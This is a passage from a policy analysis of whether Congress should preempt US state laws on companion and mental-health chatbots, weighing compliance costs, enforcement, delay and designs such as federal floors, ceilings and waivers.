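Telephone law supports the cost argument best, because companies could not always separate local service from interstate service. Car manufacturers would also struggle to build a different vehicle for each state. Privacy law supports the argument less, because the trillion-dollar ITIF estimate that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites counts near-identical state laws as separate burdens.

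Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, replies that there is no evidence AI companies are unable to comply with state laws. That is probably true of the largest companies, but a company that can comply may still decide that a product isn't worth the effort of complying.

The Chamber also reports that 65 percent of small business owners worry that other states' privacy laws will raise their costs, though this figure doesn't measure actual costs. Alvarez concedes that small AI firms' complaints may have some basis, but argues that the largest companies would gain at least as much from preemption. Legislators can help small firms more directly by exempting them from the most expensive duties, as California does by delaying its audits.

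But exempting companies with low revenue or few staff could leave many children unprotected, because a small company can have millions of users, as Character Technologies did. A state could excuse a startup from an annual audit but still require a crisis protocol.

For a small operator, lawsuits may be a greater danger than paperwork. If 10,000 users in Oregon each proved an injury from one missing notice, the state's $1,000 minimum award would cost the operator $10 million. A state could reduce that risk without Congress by capping the total award for a first mistake.

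### One large state and contradictory duties

Frazier and Thierer also accuse California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of imposing their views on the country, noting that these four states account for almost a quarter of more than 1,000 AI bills. That share is roughly proportionate to their population, since nearly a quarter of Americans live there. The R Street Institute letter argues that a few states could set national standards in practice and so undermine democratic accountability. For example, Texans cannot vote against a California legislator whose rule changes the chatbots they use.

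The strength of this objection depends on what a state regulates. A company usually trains a model once for all its users, so a state rule on training could change the product everywhere. Notices, time limits and age checks are easier to confine to one state. The objection is weakest for AI therapy, since Slingshot AI could withdraw its app from Illinois in response to the state's ban.

Companion chatbot laws are also hard to describe as a project of Democratic states, because four of the twelve states are Republican-led. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress on June 16 to remove preemption from the Great American AI Act. State legislators have an interest in keeping their power, but the near-even split suggests that many Republicans do not see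 preemption as protection from Democratic states.

The Chamber's example of contradictory duties comes from outside chatbot law. Maryland restricts the collection of sensitive data, while Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have barred AI systems with discriminatory effects. A company that cannot collect data on customers' race may struggle to check whether its system treats racial groups differently. Colorado removed this tension before the act took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast.

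Chatbot operators face a similar tension because Oregon requires them to help suicidal users, while California and Connecticut limit their ability to provide treatment to children. Congress could resolve this by specifying that a crisis intervention does not count as treatment, while leaving the rest of each state's law alone.

Alvarez expects Congress to step in when state laws truly conflict, as it did in the 1990s when it passed Section 230 after courts disagreed about online platforms' liability. Section 230 is an awkward precedent for this argument because it did far more than settle that disagreement, and families lost claims unrelated to the dispute.

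### Delay and lost protection

Opponents of preemption say that states pass laws while Congress is still debating. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, calls states "regulators of first resort" for new technologies. In data privacy, for example, every state passed a breach notification law without waiting for Congress, which still has not passed a general privacy law.

The two sides blame each other for federal delay. Alvarez notes that companies complain about differing state laws after opposing the federal privacy bills that would have replaced those laws. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* blames safety advocates for derailing two 2017 bills that would have created a federal framework for driverless cars and preempted some state rules. Neither account explains all of the delay, since members of Congress also disagreed over preemption and private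 lawsuits. Suspending state chatbot laws until Congress acts could leave users waiting for years.

However, delay is not an argument against a federal floor, because without one, children in the 38 states that have no companion chatbot laws could wait as long for protection as residents of the last states to pass data breach laws did.

Child-safety advocates worry that a weak federal law would replace stronger state ones. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told a House subcommittee that the bills before it would probably reduce children's protection under state law, according to StateScoop's *Federal preemption could disrupt states' child safety protections, expert warns*. The spam law shows that this can happen. The House has since turned the KIDS Act into a floor, so the warning now applies more to a general AI bill.

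Supporters of preemption often answer that general law would still protect people. But Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* notes that AI companies oppose new laws by arguing that existing law is enough, and then argue in court that existing law does not cover them. In the chatbot suits, they say that a chatbot is a service, not a product, and that they owe no duty of care to people who use it for therapy. The judge in *Garcia* rejected similar arguments, but other judges might accept them. Preemption could therefore take away a family's rights under a chatbot statute, and a court could then reject the family's claims under general law.

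Just Security also criticises the White House's proposal to stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. A person may lawfully flatter a lonely friend and beg him to keep talking, so an operator could argue that, under the proposal, a state may not restrict a companion chatbot that does the same to thousands of adults. Illinois could defend its ban on AI therapy more easily, because it also forbids unlicensed people to provide therapy.

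How much protection users would lose through preemption depends on whether the state laws work, and hardly anyone has tested them. Users would lose little if a federal law preempted a requirement to show a notice they ignore, but suicidal teenagers could die if it preempted a crisis protocol that brings them help. This uncertainty is a reason to study the laws, but it also weakens the claim that preemption would certainly cause great harm.

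### Enforcement and learning

State enforcement is one of the few points on which the two sides partly agree. The Chamber wants Congress to write the rules but supports letting state attorneys general enforce them. Opponents of preemption want states to write rules as well.

State governments may lack the staff for the most technical work. Bullock gives the example of an Illinois law that requires audits of companies developing the most advanced AI models. Auditors must follow generally accepted standards, but the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules. The companies choose and pay their auditors, who may compete to be the least demanding. California's audits of companion chatbots could have the same weakness if operators choose their own auditors.

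Other duties need much less expertise. Needham's inspectors enforced its tobacco age limit by making test purchases, and a state could check crisis protocols by sending chatbots test messages. Licensing boards already know how to investigate people who offer therapy without a licence. These examples support state enforcement of notices, crisis referrals and therapy bans, but they give less support to fifty separate systems for auditing how companies train their models.

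Opponents of preemption also argue that Congress can learn from the states. The Great American AI Act offers some evidence of this. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the draft as turning leading state laws on transparency and auditing into national standards, and Bullock finds passages copied almost word for word from California. But California's law had been in force for only about five months when the sponsors released their draft, so they had very little evidence of its results.

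That kind of copying can still save time and spread useful definitions. It does not show that Congress would wait for evidence on chatbots, and the welfare experiments of the 1990s suggest that Congress might not. The argument from learning is strongest when a federal law funds evaluations and requires someone to act on the results.

### Designs between a full ban and full state control

Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025), published by LawAI, makes four proposals for preempting state AI laws:

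- Congress should displace state law only on subjects that its own policy covers.
- It should choose fairly narrow categories of state law that it already understands.
- It should leave a subject without any rules only after deciding that nobody should regulate it.
- It should set a short time limit, perhaps two years, so that Congress can revise the division of power.

Other designs would set a federal floor, have states enforce federal standards, or let stricter states apply for waivers. Suppose Congress enacted the KIDS Act's chatbot duties on January 1, 2027, but with a different rule on state law. The results for two existing state rules would be as follows.

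| Rule on state law | Washington's hourly reminder for minors | Illinois's ban on AI therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Stays in force | Stays in force |
| Ceiling on subjects the federal act covers | Displaced by the federal notice rule | Stays in force |
| Two-year ban on enforcing all state chatbot laws | Suspended until 2029 | Suspended until 2029 |
| Ceiling on all chatbot rules, with waivers | In force only if Washington gets a waiver | In force only if Illinois gets a waiver |

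Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that Frank Pallone, who negotiated the House compromise, called the KIDS Act "a floor, not the ceiling". A floor preserves the most state protection but does little to reduce differences between states. Its main weakness is that courts may struggle to decide which law protects people more. For example, a ban on companion chatbots for minors could protect a 15-year-old from emotional dependence but also prevent her from seeing a hotline number that a chatbot would have shown her. Broadband Breakfast raises the same problem about Trahan's November proposal to turn the FRONTIER Act into a floor. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by telling courts to uphold a state rule unless a company proves that the rule weakens protection.

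Bullock's first proposal is a ceiling that matches the federal rule, and Ruane also wants the scope of preemption to match the scope of federal protection. The FRONTIER Act matches its preemption to the subjects it regulates, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The weakness of this approach is that two rules on the same subject can differ greatly in strength, as Washington's reminder and the federal notice do. A broader federal bill could displace more state rules. The SAFE KIDS Act, from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, addresses harmful content and emotional dependence, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). If its sponsors added a matching ceiling, it could displace state rules on romantic role-play even if its own rules were weaker.

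**Narrow categories.** Bullock cites a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball that would require AI companies to publish safety information and, in return, preempt four kinds of state law, including laws on disclosure and "mental health". Bullock considers the mental health category much too broad and thinks Ball meant laws on AI therapy. Even a narrower version could replace Illinois's therapy ban with a transparency rule that does nothing for patients, which fits poorly with Bullock's first proposal. Narrow categories also require Congress to legislate again as problems appear, and it has struggled to pass even one AI law.

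**Deliberate deregulation.** When Congress ended most control of air fares, it expected competition between airlines to protect passengers. Competition may not protect a lonely teenager, because an operator can gain users by making its chatbot harder to leave. Hung warns that preemption without a substitute risks becoming "disguised deregulation" and thinks courts might resist it. Courts would probably uphold a clear statute, as they have upheld the airline act. The main weakness of Bullock's condition is that Congress could meet it by declaring that chatbots need no rules, even if that were wrong.

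Bullock would rather a federal ban on state AI laws expire after two years than three, because ChatGPT was not yet public three years before he wrote. A short limit would reduce the damage from a bad decision, but Congress might keep extending it, as it did with the ban on internet taxes. Even a two-year ban would delay the evidence Congress needs, since most companion chatbot laws would not take effect until 2029. Hung notes that the 2025 moratorium did not tie its end to a policy milestone, such as passing federal safety rules.

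**Federal standards enforced by states.** The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who opt in seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. This design adds enforcers without adding rules. Its weakness is that states can enforce only the federal standard, even if it proves poor. If that standard requires "reasonable" measures, attorneys general may also interpret it differently and recreate some of the variation between states.

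**Waivers.** More than a dozen states adopted the stricter emission rules that California set under its Clean Air Act waiver, according to Alvarez. But California lost federal approval for those rules in 2025, and chatbot waivers would be just as vulnerable to a change of administration. Congress could approve waivers automatically unless an agency showed within 90 days that the state's rule would make users less safe. That would give states more security, though an agency could still find a pretext to refuse.

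### Where the comparisons break down

Chatbots have changed much faster than the products in the older cases. Bullock uses electricity to argue that Congress should divide power over a new technology gradually. Americans first used electricity at home in the 1880s, about half of homes had it by 1925, and Congress divided its regulation between federal and state governments in 1935. ChatGPT reached the public only in late 2022. If the same process took fifty years for chatbots, a generation of children could use them before anyone settled the rules.

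This speed counts against any fixed rule, federal or state. California replaced much of its first companion chatbot law within a year, while Congress can take decades to revise a statute. A state can correct a mistake sooner, but operators then have to follow more changes. A federal agency with power to update its standards could also act quickly if its leaders wanted to.

An operator can alter a chatbot by location much more easily than a manufacturer can alter a car, which weakens the Chamber's comparisons with car safety standards and telephone networks. But location controls are imperfect, since a teenager in Seattle can use a virtual private network to hide her location and get the version for Idaho.

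Unlike seat belts and airbags, chatbots produce speech. The free-speech group FIRE objects that the KIDS Act would give state and federal officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet", according to Roll Call. The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states, so if a court decided that California could not stop a chatbot from praising a child too much, a federal rule with the same wording would probably fail too. Preemption would not protect operators or users from this legal uncertainty.

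Mental-health chatbots fit the four older fields less well than companion chatbots do. A company that sells a treatment for depression should have to show that it works, as drug and device makers often must. Neither a car-style standard nor a warning label would show whether the treatment works. Federal regulators are better placed than fifty states to judge a large clinical trial, but states have more experience supervising the therapists who might use the chatbot. Congress could therefore reasonably give the FDA more control over tested mental-health chatbots without giving any federal agency sole control over companion chatbots.
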